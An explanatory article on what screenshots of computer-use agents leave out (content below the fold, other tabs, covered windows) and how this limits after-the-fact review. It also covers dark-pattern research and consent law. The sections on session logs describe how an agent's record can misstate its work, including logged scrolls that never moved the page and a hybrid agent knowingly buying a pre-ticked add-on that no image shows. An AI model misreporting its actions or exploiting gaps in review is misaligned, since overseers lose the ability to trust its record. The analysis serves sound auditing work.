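# What screenshots of computer-use agents miss below the fold, in other tabs and in background windows

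## Which parts of an agent's session does a screenshot leave out?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or desktop by clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. It works mainly from screenshots taken throughout the session, and people who check its work afterwards usually look at the same images. Both therefore depend on what the screenshots show, but these leave out much of an ordinary session: the lower part of a long page, background tabs and whatever is behind the front window.

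### The capture loop

Google's *Computer use*, the developer guide for its Gemini models, describes a cycle that begins when the developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns an action, such as a click at a given coordinate. The program carries out the action in the browser and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model stops returning actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls this cycle the "agent loop", and OpenAI describes a close variant. In all three, the developer's code, not the model, moves the mouse and takes the screenshots, so the developer determines what area each screenshot covers.

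An agent can take several actions between screenshots. Anthropic's models often return several actions in a single turn (click, type, take a screenshot), and Anthropic asks for an image only in response to the screenshot and zoom commands. A text reply such as "OK" is enough for the others. Anthropic says its models typically end a group of actions with a screenshot, and that developers can require one. OpenAI recommends a fresh screenshot after a short group of actions. Google's sample code runs the whole group, takes one screenshot at the end and attaches that image to every result. An agent can therefore fill in five fields of a form and leave only one image, showing the final state.

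These screenshots also serve as a record of the session. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) advises developers to log every action with a screenshot at each step, so that they can audit the session when something goes wrong. Google gives similar advice and also recommends keeping the prompts and safety responses. The recorded sequence of observations and actions is called the trajectory, and Anthropic supplies a viewer that steps through one turn by turn. The easiest way to keep this record is to save the images that the model has already received. If the person who delegated the task didn't watch, those images may be the only pictures of the session. Anthropic tells users of its Chrome extension that the agent keeps working when they switch to another tab.

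### What lies outside the frame

The viewport is the part of a web page that the browser window shows at a given moment. The fold is the viewport's lower edge before any scrolling. A screenshot captures only what is on the screen, so it omits everything below the fold. Anthropic's zoom command does not help, since it enlarges a region already on the screen.

The *Visual viewport* entry in MDN, a widely used reference for web developers, separately defines the visual viewport as the portion of the page currently visible, which shrinks when a user pinches to zoom in. The distinction rarely matters at normal zoom, and "viewport" here means the visible rectangle.

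A scroll container is a box inside a page or dialog that scrolls separately from the page, such as the box of terms above an "I agree" button. Scrolling the page moves the box but doesn't scroll the text inside it. To read the rest, the agent has to scroll with the pointer over the box, which is why Google's and Anthropic's scroll actions accept a coordinate as well as a direction. If the box is 200 pixels tall and holds 3,000 pixels of text, an agent that takes screenshots while scrolling down the entire page captures only a fifteenth of the terms. A reviewer can easily miss this gap because the whole box appears in the image.

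A browser window shows one tab at a time, so a screenshot contains at most the titles of the other, hidden tabs. A page can also open a new tab without the agent asking for one. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a case where the agent clicks a "Pricing" link, which opens in a new tab. Unless the developer's program reports the new tab, the model has to request a list of tabs to discover it.

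A screenshot leaves out background windows that other windows cover, because the operating system puts only the front layer on the screen. It also leaves out minimized windows, which take up no area on the screen even though they are still open and their programs may still be running. The contents of a second display are missing too, unless the capture spans both displays. Anthropic's reference setup avoids the second-display problem by giving the agent one virtual display, but a person who runs an agent on a computer with two monitors does not have that protection.

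Browsers track some of what a screenshot leaves out. Under the page visibility rules from W3C (2017), the web's main standards body, a page counts as "hidden" when the browser is minimized or the page is on a background tab. MDN also lists a page as hidden when another program completely covers its window, but the W3C rules allow the browser to report that page as visible, to accommodate screen magnifiers and similar aids. A developer who logged this status with each screenshot would learn about hidden tabs and minimized windows, but could not rely on it for covered ones. The status also wouldn't show whether a page continues below the fold, because a page counts as visible even when only part of it is on screen.

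### Page captures and desktop captures

"Screenshot" is the usual word for two different images, and the difference decides what a reviewer can conclude from them.

The browser produces a page capture. Google's and OpenAI's browser examples use `page.screenshot()` from Playwright, a browser automation library. By default, it captures the viewport of one page. Anthropic's browser tool also returns the viewport, with "no surrounding desktop or window frame", and captures the active tab unless the agent names another.

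A desktop capture comes from the operating system. OpenAI's desktop example uses `pyautogui.screenshot()`, from a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic defines the screenshot in its computer use tool as the full display.

| Part of the session | Page capture | Desktop capture |
|---|---|---|
| Page inside the viewport | Yes | Yes, where no other window covers it |
| Page below the fold | No | No |
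| Unscrolled text in a scroll container | No | No |
| Address bar, tab strip, system menus | No | Yes, if on screen |
| Page in a hidden tab | No, unless the command names that tab | Its title at most |
| Covered window of another program | No | No |
| Minimized window of another program | No | A taskbar entry at most |
| Second display | No | Only if the capture spans both |

Anthropic warns that some dropdown menus open as part of the operating system's interface rather than as part of the page. A page capture leaves these menus out, even though a person at the screen could read them, so the agent can look incompetent when the menu was missing from the image it received. However, a page capture does not depend on which window is in front. Google's sample code includes a setting for whether the browser appears on the developer's screen, and the browser can produce the image either way.

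A desktop capture gives a reviewer more context. The address bar identifies the site, the tab strip shows whether other tabs are open, and a dialog from another program is visible if it is on top. However, the capture shows less of the page. On a desktop of 1280 by 720 pixels, toolbars and a taskbar with a combined height of 120 pixels leave a viewport only 600 pixels tall.

A reviewer who does not know which kind of image is in the log can wrongly conclude from a page capture that no other tabs or programs were open. The capture would look the same with twenty of them open.

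### A checkout page in numbers

In a hypothetical online shop, the checkout page is 4,320 pixels tall and the viewport is 1280 by 720 pixels, the size that Anthropic recommended in May 2026 as a starting point for most uses. One screenshot shows a sixth of the page. The first screenful holds the item, the delivery address and a saved card. A box for product insurance, which the shop has already ticked, is 1,900 pixels from the top, in the third screenful. The "Place order" button is in a bar that a standard style setting fixes to the bottom of the viewport. As Google's *Introducing visualViewport* shows, elements with this setting stay put while the page scrolls beneath them, so the button is in every screenshot of the page, including the first.

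A user tells an agent to buy an item. The first screenshot shows the right product, the right address and a button, so the agent clicks. The next screenshot shows a confirmation page. The purchase included an insurance policy, but neither screenshot shows the checkbox that added it. If a running total is visible, a careful reader might notice that it is $92 instead of the expected $80 and suspect that something was added, but the total wouldn't reveal what.

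The agent would probably have needed to scroll five times to see the box. The box enters the viewport once the page has moved by more than 1,180 pixels. Google's scroll action moves 300 pixels by default, so four scrolls move the page 1,200 pixels and leave the box 20 pixels above the lower edge, where the order bar probably covers it. A fifth scroll brings it to 400 pixels from the top, in plain view, and an agent that takes a screenshot after every scroll would capture it there.

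Twelve scrolls reach the bottom of the page. If the agent issues all twelve as one group and captures once at the end, that image covers the stretch from 3,600 to 4,320 pixels, and the insurance box, which is higher up the page, is still in none of the images. This trajectory is arguably worse for the reviewer than the one with no scrolling, because the action log now lists a full pass down the page, which makes the agent look thorough. A full-page capture, an image of the page's whole scrollable length, could have included the box.

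### Three questions about any missing item

In a dispute over the insurance, people are likely to ask whether the agent "saw" it. That could mean whether the content was present, whether the agent perceived it, or whether the record shows it. These questions have different answers and require different evidence.

A screenshot that shows a box proves that the box was on the page, but its absence from a set of screenshots doesn't prove that it was missing. The DOM, the browser's structured model of the page, is better evidence because it includes elements that are out of view. One of OpenAI's sample programs has the model open a closed panel and report a pickup code, then queries the DOM to confirm that the panel is open before printing the model's answer. However, some pages build parts of a long list only as the user scrolls towards them, so those parts may not be in the DOM yet when the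 agent clicks.

An agent can perceive only what reaches the model. A screenshot-only agent cannot perceive a box that appears in none of its screenshots, though it might guess that checkouts tend to have one. A hybrid agent also receives the page structure as text, which can include elements outside the viewport.

An agent may also miss details that are inside the frame. Anthropic calculates that a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 by 2160 screen shrinks to about 5 pixels when the developer scales the image down to 1280 by 720, and it may be impossible to tell whether a box that small is ticked. Screenshots also drop out of the model's working context as a session goes on, since each uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which models process text and images. In its 2026 guidance, Anthropic suggested keeping the latest three screenshots and replacing older ones, 25 at a time, with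 a line of placeholder text. For its newest models, it prefers that its own servers do the clearing. An agent may have received an image of the checkbox early in a long session but no longer have that image when it makes a payment.

The record of a session contains whatever the developer saved, which may differ from what the model had in its context. A log may keep images that left the context long ago. If the developer saves the screenshots but discards the page text, the log lacks part of the input a hybrid agent used.

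In the invented checkout, the insurance box was on the page, but the screenshot-only agent did not perceive it and the record does not show it. If a hybrid agent used the same shop and only its images were logged, the screenshots from the two agents could be identical, even though the hybrid agent had the words "product insurance" and the state of the tick in its input before it clicked. The screenshot-only agent failed to look down the page, while the hybrid agent had the information and bought the policy anyway. These faults need different remedies, but a reviewer cannot tell from the images alone which one occurred.

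## Can an agent perceive or act on something that no screenshot shows?

A screenshot-only agent cannot perceive a box below the fold until it scrolls there. A hybrid agent can read about the box in the page text and tick or untick it before any screenshot shows it. Either agent can also act on the box without perceiving it, as when it clicks "Place order" in the hypothetical checkout and unknowingly buys the insurance.

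### What a screenshot-only agent learns by scrolling

Google's sample code sends the model the page's web address and any error message with each screenshot, but not the page's height or scroll position. To find out whether the page continues, the model has to rely on visual hints, such as a paragraph cut off at the lower edge, or scroll and compare the new image with the old one. It can't click anything below the fold, because the code converts the model's coordinates into points inside the viewport.

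*How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how four screenshot-only agents choose an item from a long page, using saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR. The viewport was 1280 by 1200 pixels and each scroll moved it 600 pixels, so most parts of a page could each appear in two successive images. The agents kept a history of earlier images and could scroll back up to choose an earlier item. With these settings, the insurance box 1,900 pixels down the checkout page would come into view after two scrolls.

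The first item on each page was the target. The researchers made 48 versions of it that differed in appearance or placement but not in content, and ran each version 50 times. They counted how often the agent clicked the target and how often its written reasoning mentioned it. Some versions moved the target into a banner, header or sidebar, while others moved it to the middle or end of the list. Moving it to the end had the clearest effect:

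| Agent | Clicked when first | Clicked when last | Mentioned when first | Mentioned when last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 36% | 1% | 65% | 15% |
| UI-TARS 7B | 26% | 11% | 56% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32% | 12% | 55% | 42% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 28% | 3% | 41% | 33% |

Across agents and sites, the drop for last place is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003). The evidence for the middle of the list is weaker (p = 0.098), and the overall tests showed no reliable effect for the banner, header or sidebar.

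An agent could fail to click the last item because it stopped scrolling too early, or because it saw the item and preferred another. The agents were instructed to start each turn by listing every item on the screen, so their mentions of the last item are some evidence of which happened. OpenAI's agent mentioned it so rarely that it probably seldom scrolled that far. Qwen3-VL's mentions fell much less than its clicks, so it seems to have often reached the item and passed it over. However, the agents mentioned the target in only 41% to 65% of trials even when it was first on the page, where it was presumably in the opening image, so a missing mention is weak evidence that an item was out of view. Scroll distances would be much better evidence, but Yu and colleagues do not report them.

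I would expect less scrolling at a real checkout.

 

The agents in the study were asked for the best item on the page and invited to scroll, but an agent asked to buy one product has no reason to look further once it can see the button. Three of the four agents were also small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to larger models.

### Scrolls that do nothing

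An agent can also ask to scroll without the page moving. Google lists scrolling among the actions its models may request, but the Python sample that carries out those actions has no code for scrolling. The program prints a warning for the developer, then sends the model a normal result with no error and a new screenshot of the same view. Google expects developers to write their own version of this program, but anyone who runs the sample unchanged will get a log listing scrolls that never happened.

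A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Browser subagent scroll commands silently fail on pages with dynamic content*, describes a similar fault in a finished product. The agent reported that it had scrolled, but the page either stayed still or jumped back to the top. The user could scroll the same page by hand in the same browser. This single anecdote doesn't show how common the fault is.

In both cases, the model receives an unchanged image after a scroll, as it would if it had reached the bottom of the page or if the pointer was over a scroll container with nothing left to scroll. The agent may conclude that it has seen the whole page when it has seen only the top. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the images before and after each scroll. The browser's scroll position is less reliable because, in the forum user's case, the number sometimes changed while the visible page stayed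 at the top.

### The page as text

Hybrid agents avoid much of this problem because they can read text without scrolling. That text usually comes from one of two structures.

In the DOM, each element has a tag, such as "button" or "input", and may have text and attributes, such as an identifier or a starting value. The accessibility tree is a shorter version that the browser or operating system provides for screen readers and other assistive software. It gives each element a role, a name and a state. For a checkbox, these are "checkbox", its label and whether it is ticked.

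The accessibility tree, like the DOM, can extend below the fold. *Offscreen, Invisible and Size*, a guide from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that the browser labels some entries in the tree "offscreen". Tools for people who use a mouse or switch should ignore those entries, but a screen reader may need them to reach content below the fold.

Playwright MCP, which lets a language model operate a browser, sends the model an accessibility tree instead of screenshots. In an example from Playwright's *Snapshots*, the tree for a to-do list includes the line `checkbox "Toggle Todo" [ref=e10]`. The model clicks that box by sending the reference `e10` instead of coordinates. At the checkout, the agent could learn from a similar line that a box named "Product insurance" exists and is ticked before scrolling down the page.

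Text and images can also cover different amounts of the same page. Playwright's *Screenshots & PDF*, a page about its command-line tool, describes the text command as a "full page snapshot", but a full-page image requires an extra setting. An agent that uses both defaults could have text from the entire checkout page but an image of only the top sixth.

The text can also be incomplete. Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends screenshots for maps, charts, drawing areas and custom controls that lack accessibility labels. If a shop draws a fee as part of a picture below the fold, both the text and the first screenshot may miss it. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), which describes a set of tools for desktop agents, warns that real accessibility trees can be incomplete, out of date or misleading. A tree can also contain buttons that developers added only for screen-reader users, which no screenshot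 would show however far the agent scrolled.

### Clicking a box below the fold

An agent that identifies an element by reference can leave the scrolling to the automation tool. Playwright's *Actions* lists the steps of an ordinary click:

1. Wait until the element is in the DOM.
2. Wait until the page displays it and it stops moving.
3. Scroll it into view.
4. Wait until no other element covers the point to click, then click.

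When a tool scrolls to an element before clicking it, the action log may contain no scroll, because the agent requested only the click. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* counts an element as "visible" if it has a size and the page's style does not hide it, even if it is outside the viewport or fully transparent. *Interacting with Elements*, from the web testing tool Cypress, describes similar scrolling that also moves any scroll container around the element.

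Some actions don't scroll the page. If a program tells Playwright to tick a box that is already ticked, the command finishes before the scrolling step. Playwright can also send a click event straight to an element without checking whether it is visible or covered. On a Mac, TACTILE can use a control's built-in "press" action instead of clicking a point on the screen.

The hybrid agent in the earlier example bought the policy without leaving any image of the box. A hybrid agent that declines the policy can leave gaps too:

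- It unticks the box and then takes a screenshot. The image shows an empty box, but no image shows that the shop had ticked it in advance.
- It unticks the box and places the order before the next screenshot. The only new image is the confirmation page.

The agent made an informed choice each time, but the images don't show the information it used. A text log could record it. Playwright's command-line tool saves an accessibility tree to a file after every command, according to its *Snapshots* page. Liu and colleagues save both the full state of the interface and the shorter list prepared for the model. A developer can then check whether a control was missing from the start, removed before the model received the list, or included but not chosen.

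### How much of the text reaches the model

Developers often shorten the text because full pages are expensive to process. The method they choose determines which off-view elements survive.

Browser Use, an open-source framework, combines an indexed DOM with screenshots, as Pydantic's *Browser Use* describes. In an earlier version, the `viewport_expansion` setting controlled how far beyond the viewport the text extended, with a default of 500 pixels. A value of 0 limited the text to elements in the viewport, and -1 included the whole page. With a 720-pixel viewport, the default would have covered the first 1,220 pixels of the checkout page and left out the insurance box at 1,900. Browser Use's *All Parameters*, the current list of browser settings, no longer includes this option, but it does include `paint_order_filtering`, which is on by default and removes elements hidden behind others.

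The command-line tool agent-browser returns the full accessibility tree unless the developer filters it. agent-browser's *Snapshots* lists filters by type, depth and section of the page, and recommends the one that keeps only interactive elements such as buttons, links and inputs. That filter should keep the insurance checkbox wherever it is on the page, but it could remove a paragraph explaining that the policy renews every year. A depth limit could remove the checkbox itself if the shop's code nests it deeply enough.

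TACTILE uses visibility and other factors to rank the controls it finds, then gives the model a shortened list. A control that is out of view may therefore rank lower, even though the full log contains it.

### Whether more text helps

*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better with short or detailed text on WorkArena L1, a set of 330 office tasks such as filling in forms, sorting lists and ordering items. For one model, GPT-5.1, the accessibility tree averaged about 6,700 tokens per step, compared with about 57,000 for the page's HTML.

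Stronger models did better with the HTML. GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 55.8% to 73.3% at its high reasoning setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 52.4% to 67.0%. Many weaker models did worse. For example, gpt-oss-20b's success rate fell from 46.4% to 27.6%. Adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree helped GPT-5.1 by only 3.9 percentage points and Claude by 1.2.

Most of GPT-5.1's gain from the HTML came from filtering and sorting lists. The HTML made almost no difference to GPT-5.1 on ordering tasks, the closest match to a checkout, but those tasks accounted for more than half of gpt-oss-20b's loss.

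Enomoto and colleagues suggest that stronger models used layout details in the HTML to avoid clicking covered elements, while weaker models more often referred to elements that didn't exist. They did not test this explanation by removing the layout details, or compare text from the viewport with text from the whole page, so their results don't show that off-view content caused the gains. All the tasks ran on one business platform, and results may differ on online shops.

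In a follow-up, *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of page details whose removal made an agent fail. On WorkArena, the set averaged about two details, such as a button's label or an attribute. They then tuned a program to shorten pages while keeping these details. Each step became 2.2 times faster, and the agent kept 84% of its original success rate.

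This approach could be risky for add-ons because it treats a detail as essential only if the task fails without it. If a test counts any completed order as a success, the insurance box is not essential, and a program tuned on that test could remove it. The agent would then buy the policy without perceiving the box, even though it received text from the page.

### Four outcomes at the checkout

An agent can notice the box and still make a bad decision, so SusBench compares agent types by what they do when they encounter such designs. The table below covers only whether the agent noticed the box and whether the saved images show it.

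| Agent perceived the box | Saved images show it | What happened at the checkout | What a reviewer could conclude from the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A screenshot-only agent scrolled down, took a screenshot after each scroll and noticed the box. | The box was there, and the agent had a chance to notice it. |
| Yes | No | A hybrid agent read about the box in the page text and clicked "Place order". The developer saved only the screenshots. | Nothing about the box. |
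| No | Yes | The developer saved an image of the whole page but sent the model only the viewport. | The box was there. The reviewer could wrongly assume that the agent received the same image. |
| No | No | A screenshot-only agent clicked "Place order" without scrolling. | Nothing about the box. |

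## What do research and law say about options and terms placed below the fold?

People also buy things and accept terms that they never scrolled to. Researchers have run large experiments on where websites put privacy choices, and courts have ruled since the early 2000s on whether terms bind a person who never saw them. The researchers and courts nearly always assume that a human is at the screen.

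A designer can keep something out of sight by putting it further down the page, so that people have to scroll to it, or by putting it behind a link, a menu or a "more options" button, so that they have to click. The two are easy to confuse. In the hypothetical checkout, scrolling reveals the insurance box. If the policy's terms are on another page, the buyer also has to click a link to read them.

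### When placement becomes a dark pattern

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they did not intend. A well-known classification by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues includes a group called "sneaking". *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) describes sneaking as misrepresenting what a user is doing, or delaying information that the user would probably object to.

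Placement below the fold can delay information in this way, but it often doesn't. A long page has to put something at the bottom, and putting the returns address there doesn't cost buyers money. The placement is more suspect when the seller's preferred button is in view but the fact that would change the buyer's mind is not. The checkout is an example, because "Place order" is in every screenful and the insurance is in the third.

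The insurance box also uses preselection, a dark pattern in which an option that benefits the seller is already ticked. The two patterns reinforce each other because a buyer who never sees the box pays for the policy, which would not happen if the box started empty.

### Opt-out links at the bottom of the page

California's privacy law, the CCPA, requires businesses to provide a "clear and conspicuous" homepage link that residents can use to tell them not to sell their personal information. *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous* (O'Connor, Siebel and colleagues, 2020) examined how the 500 most popular US websites provided this link just after enforcement began and again six months later. The percentages below cover the sites that had such a link.

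| Where the opt-out link was | Desktop, July 2020 | Mobile, July 2020 | Desktop, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the bottom of the page | 98.7% | 94.2% | 98.3% |
| Visible only after scrolling | 97.4% | 93.5% | 92.8% |
| Behind a menu or other click | 1.9% | 12.3% | 8.9% |

The fall from 97.4% to 92.8% came from sites that had moved the link into a menu, so it isn't good evidence of progress. In January 2021, only five sites showed the link without scrolling or clicking. On phones, the menus had 17 different labels, including "Get Help" and "Explore", which give little hint of a privacy choice.

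Scrolling to the bottom did not always reveal the link. About 12% of the sites with a link also showed an unrelated cookie or privacy banner, which often covered the bottom of the screen. Visitors then had to dismiss the banner to see the link, which on some sites required accepting cookies.

O'Connor and colleagues then built a news website and showed its 1,726 visitors different versions of the opt-out. One version had only a link at the bottom of the page, so this experiment measured the effect of placing the opt-out where visitors had to scroll to see it. The other versions had a banner in one of several positions. Most visitors came from a Google advertisement and did not know they were in a study.

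On desktop, 8.6% of visitors with only the link opted out, compared with 19.3% of those with a banner. On phones, the figures were 1.1% and 16.3%. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the fold, because the banner is also larger than the link, appears without being asked for, and has buttons. Testing the same small link at the top of the page would have separated the effect of position from the effect of these other differences. The very low phone figure may reflect position, since phone pages need more scrolling, but small links are also harder to read on a phone.

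Awareness explains only part of the gap. Among paid testers surveyed after their visit, 54.5% of those with only the link knew that they could opt out, compared with 71.1% of those with a banner. Many people therefore knew about the choice but did not opt out. Across all versions, most of those who said they were uncomfortable with the sale of their data did not opt out either. Inaction is therefore poor evidence of agreement, even for people who know they have a choice.

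### Notices that are already on the screen

Utz and colleagues tested six positions for a cookie notice, all visible without scrolling or clicking. For 19 days in late 2018, they showed 14,135 visitors to a German shopping website the same notice in one of these positions. The site had 15,000 to 20,000 visitors a month, most of whom came from a search engine and looked at a single page.

The notice's position still mattered a great deal. When it was in the bottom left corner, 37.1% of visitors interacted with it, compared with 9.6% for a bar along the bottom and 2.9% for a bar along the top. Utz and colleagues think people dealt with the notice when it covered what they were trying to read, and that a bar at the top mostly covered the site's logo and header.

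O'Connor and colleagues found nearly the reverse on their news site, where a full-width bar at the top drew the most responses. They suggest several reasons for the difference, including the banners' design and the time people spent on the page, which averaged 47 seconds on the news site but was only a few seconds for most visitors to the shop. No single position seems to be best on every site. In both experiments, many people ignored a notice in plain view. When Utz and colleagues surveyed visitors afterwards, 20 of the 49 who had not interacted with the notice said they had not seen it.

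Their second experiment, with about 36,000 visitors, included a test of preselection. Some visitors saw a list of cookie categories with every box ticked, and others saw the same list with the optional boxes empty. Many websites put such a list behind a "Settings" button, but the researchers showed it immediately so that only the ticks would differ.

Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were pre-ticked and 0.16% accepted when they were empty. These percentages exclude the many visitors who ignored the notice and the smaller number who chose only some categories. Counting everyone, roughly 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything when the boxes were pre-ticked, and fewer than 0.1% did when they were empty.

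The result also holds beyond a single shop. Cookiebot, which supplies consent notices, gave the researchers about 3 million records from 2,000 websites. In those records, 98.84% accepted when the boxes were already ticked and 5.59% when they were empty.

So a pre-ticked box can decide the outcome even when it is in view. Buyers would be more likely to notice the insurance box if it were on the first screenful, but many would probably still leave it ticked. Shoppers may take more care at a checkout than the visitors did here, because insurance costs money and cookies don't, at least not directly. Researchers have since tested computer-use agents on pre-ticked add-ons as well.

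### Options behind another click

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested what happens when refusing consent takes an extra click. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited in daily life. Some pop-ups had both "accept all" and "reject all" buttons on the first page. Others had only "accept all" there, and refusing meant opening another page.

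Removing the reject button from the first page raised acceptance by 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.9 to 29.0) when the pop-up blocked the website, and by 23.1 points when it was a banner. The study was small, but it could detect an effect of this size because each person saw every design several times. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and they knew they were in a study, though the invitation described it as research on web trackers.

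This is the result people cite most often for the claim that users ignore what they can't see at once, but it isn't direct evidence about the fold, because the reject option was on another page rather than further down the same one. Participants followed the link to that page only 6.9% of the time. Some said afterwards that the pop-up had forced them to accept.

The same experiment also measured scrolling. On 560 occasions, a participant had a list of companies or purposes on the screen in a scrollable box, like the box of terms at a checkout. Participants did not scroll the list 68.6% of the time. When they did scroll, they usually went most of the way, reaching the last quarter of the list on about 20% of all occasions. These figures do not show that scrolling changed anyone's choice, because some lists were on the first page and others were behind a click, and nobody saw a version with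 the whole list laid out.

People scrolled on nearly a third of occasions, so Nouwens and colleagues go too far in concluding that anything not immediately visible "might as well not exist". Their conclusion is closer to the truth for content that takes an extra click to reach.

O'Connor and colleagues found an even stronger effect when opting out took an extra click, in a second experiment with about 2,600 visitors. When the banner had an opt-out button, 20.5% of visitors opted out. When a "More Info" link replaced the button, nobody did. The banner was in full view at the top of the page, but visitors had to click the link to reach the opt-out choice.

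There is only indirect evidence that a click hides an option better than scrolling does, because no experiment here put the same option behind a click for some people and below the fold for others. The starting conditions also differed, since visitors who needed to scroll had a visible label to find at the end of the page, while "More Info" did not mention opting out.

In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues collected the designs of 680 consent pop-ups from popular UK sites. Half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% let people reject everything in as few clicks as accepting. On 5.3% of the sites, scrolling or clicking anywhere on the page counted as consent, so these sites treated a visitor who scrolled down to look for a way to refuse as having agreed. EU law does not recognize such scrolling or clicking as consent.

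### Measuring the distance to a refusal

A study from April 2026 separates the two kinds of hiding more carefully, although it measured websites and not people. Guo and Wei (2026), in *The Privacy Placebo*, ran a script on 500 websites. On each one, the script followed the shortest visible route to the first option other than accepting, such as "Reject" or "Customize". Guo and Wei then combined four measurements into a score:

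PSI = α(D/vh) + βT + γF + δH

D is the distance scrolled in pixels and vh is the height of the viewport, so the first term counts screenfuls. T is the delay in seconds. F counts the times a keyboard user loops without getting closer to the option, and H counts the controls that stay hidden until the user opens a panel or menu. The Greek letters are weights that all equal 1 by default, so one screenful of scrolling counts as much as one second of waiting or one hidden control. Guo and Wei do not claim that people experience these as equal, and they recommend reading the four parts separately.

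With a mouse, the median distance to an option other than accepting was 0.8 screenfuls on desktop and 1.2 on mobile. The median number of hidden controls was one on both. The insurance box comes into view after about 1.6 screenfuls, twice the desktop median.

The scores also varied by layout:

| Layout of the consent notice | Sites | Median score | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal beside acceptance | 84 | 1.1 | Little to overcome |
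| Long scroll | 102 | 2.7 | Distance |
| Collapsed panels | 113 | 3.4 | Hidden controls |
| Several steps | 96 | 4.2 | Delays and extra pages |
| Mixed | 105 | 3.0 | Varies |

Counting clicks would miss some of these differences. In Guo and Wei's examples, a long-scroll notice and a collapsed-panel notice both take two clicks. Only the separate measurements show whether the user has to scroll to find the refusal option or open a panel.

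The script completed 1,327 of its 2,000 attempts, and the medians cover only the completed ones. They probably also understate the effort for a person, because the script took the shortest route, while someone new to the page might scroll past the option or open the wrong panel. Measuring how many people would give up before finishing would require an experiment with users.

### What US law expects a buyer to notice

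In the leading US case on terms below the fold, several users sued Netscape, alleging that SmartDownload, its free program for downloading files, secretly sent the company information about their downloads. Netscape replied that the program's license required them to arbitrate instead of going to court.

The download page had a tinted button labeled "Download", and the only mention of the license was further down. Visitors had to scroll to the next screen to find an invitation to "review and agree to" the terms, according to the trial court's account of the facts, reproduced by the legal database vLex. They then had to click a link to a separate page to see the terms themselves, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2003) explained to its clients.

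In *Specht v. Netscape Commc'ns Corp* (2002), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit refused to send users to arbitration under terms they had not seen. The court asked whether the users had "constructive notice", meaning that a reasonably careful person in their place would have learned of the terms. It decided that a mention on a "submerged screen" was not enough when the page urged people to download at once. In a passage quoted by the case-law site Internet Library, the court rejected the idea that people will scroll to further screens "simply because screens are there".

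The court did not require people to read terms to be bound by them. When the same users installed Netscape's browser, they had to click "Yes" beneath a scrollable box containing the browser's license. The court treated this differently because the users were shown the license and had to respond to it. Terms in a scrollable box can therefore bind a user who hasn't read them, provided the user can see that they are terms and has to agree to them.

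Later courts have followed this approach. In *Hines v. Overstock.com* (2009), a woman objected to a fee for returning a vacuum cleaner she had bought online. The link to the terms was at the bottom of the page, and she could complete her purchase without scrolling that far. A federal court in New York refused to enforce the terms' arbitration clause.

In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the link to the terms was close to the checkout buttons on some pages, where a buyer could see it without scrolling. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that even this placement did not bind buyers to the terms when nothing told them that ordering meant agreeing.

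Uber won a similar dispute in *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), also in the Second Circuit. Its sign-up screen displayed a notice that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms. The screen was uncluttered and fully visible without scrolling. Uber won even though the terms themselves were behind a link.

In these decisions, courts are less tolerant of scrolling than of clicking. A company may put its terms behind a link if a clear notice of them is on the screen, but it takes a risk if the notice itself is below the fold. In the experiments, however, an extra click deterred people at least as much as scrolling did. The courts can accept this because they ask what a careful person would notice, not how many people would open the link.

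The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law in the United States. Its 2022 staff report, *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, has a category for designs that sellers use to hide or delay "material" information, meaning information likely to affect a buyer's decision. Examples include burying a product's main limitations in dense terms of service and not disclosing mandatory fees until late in a purchase. A design can fall into this category whether the buyer would have to scroll or click to find the information.

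Earlier FTC staff guidance on online advertising, from 2013, recommends that advertisers place disclosures where people do not need to scroll. If scrolling is unavoidable, the page should use text or visual cues to encourage it, and a scroll bar alone is not enough. Under this guidance, the checkout page would need something next to the order button to tell buyers about the insurance.

California bars businesses from making people click a "do not sell" link and then scroll through a separate privacy policy to find the actual opt-out, according to MediaPost's *'Dark Patterns' Trick Consumers Into Sharing Data, Making Purchases, FTC Report Says*.

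### Pre-ticked boxes in EU law

In the *Specht* cases, courts asked whether the user had a fair chance to notice the terms. That question mostly doesn't arise under EU law on pre-ticked boxes, which requires the user to take some action.

The main rule for purchases is Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive, which requires a trader to get the buyer's express consent to any payment on top of the price of the main product. If the trader instead relied on a default that the buyer had to reject, such as a pre-ticked box, the buyer can have the extra payment back, whether or not the box was visible without scrolling.

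A buyer covered by Article 22 could reclaim the money for an add-on such as gift wrapping. The insurance in the hypothetical checkout is less certain, because the directive excludes contracts for financial services, and a court might have to decide whether the rule still covers a policy sold alongside goods. The law is clearer for air travel. In a 2012 case about the booking site ebookers.com, the EU's Court of Justice held that a website selling flights had to let customers opt in to cancellation insurance instead of including it by default, even though a separate company provided it.

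The court took the same view of consent to tracking in its *Planet49* judgment of October 2019. Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry form included a pre-ticked box allowing cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent. It reasoned in part that nobody could tell whether the user had meant to consent, because they might not have read the text beside the box or noticed the box at all.

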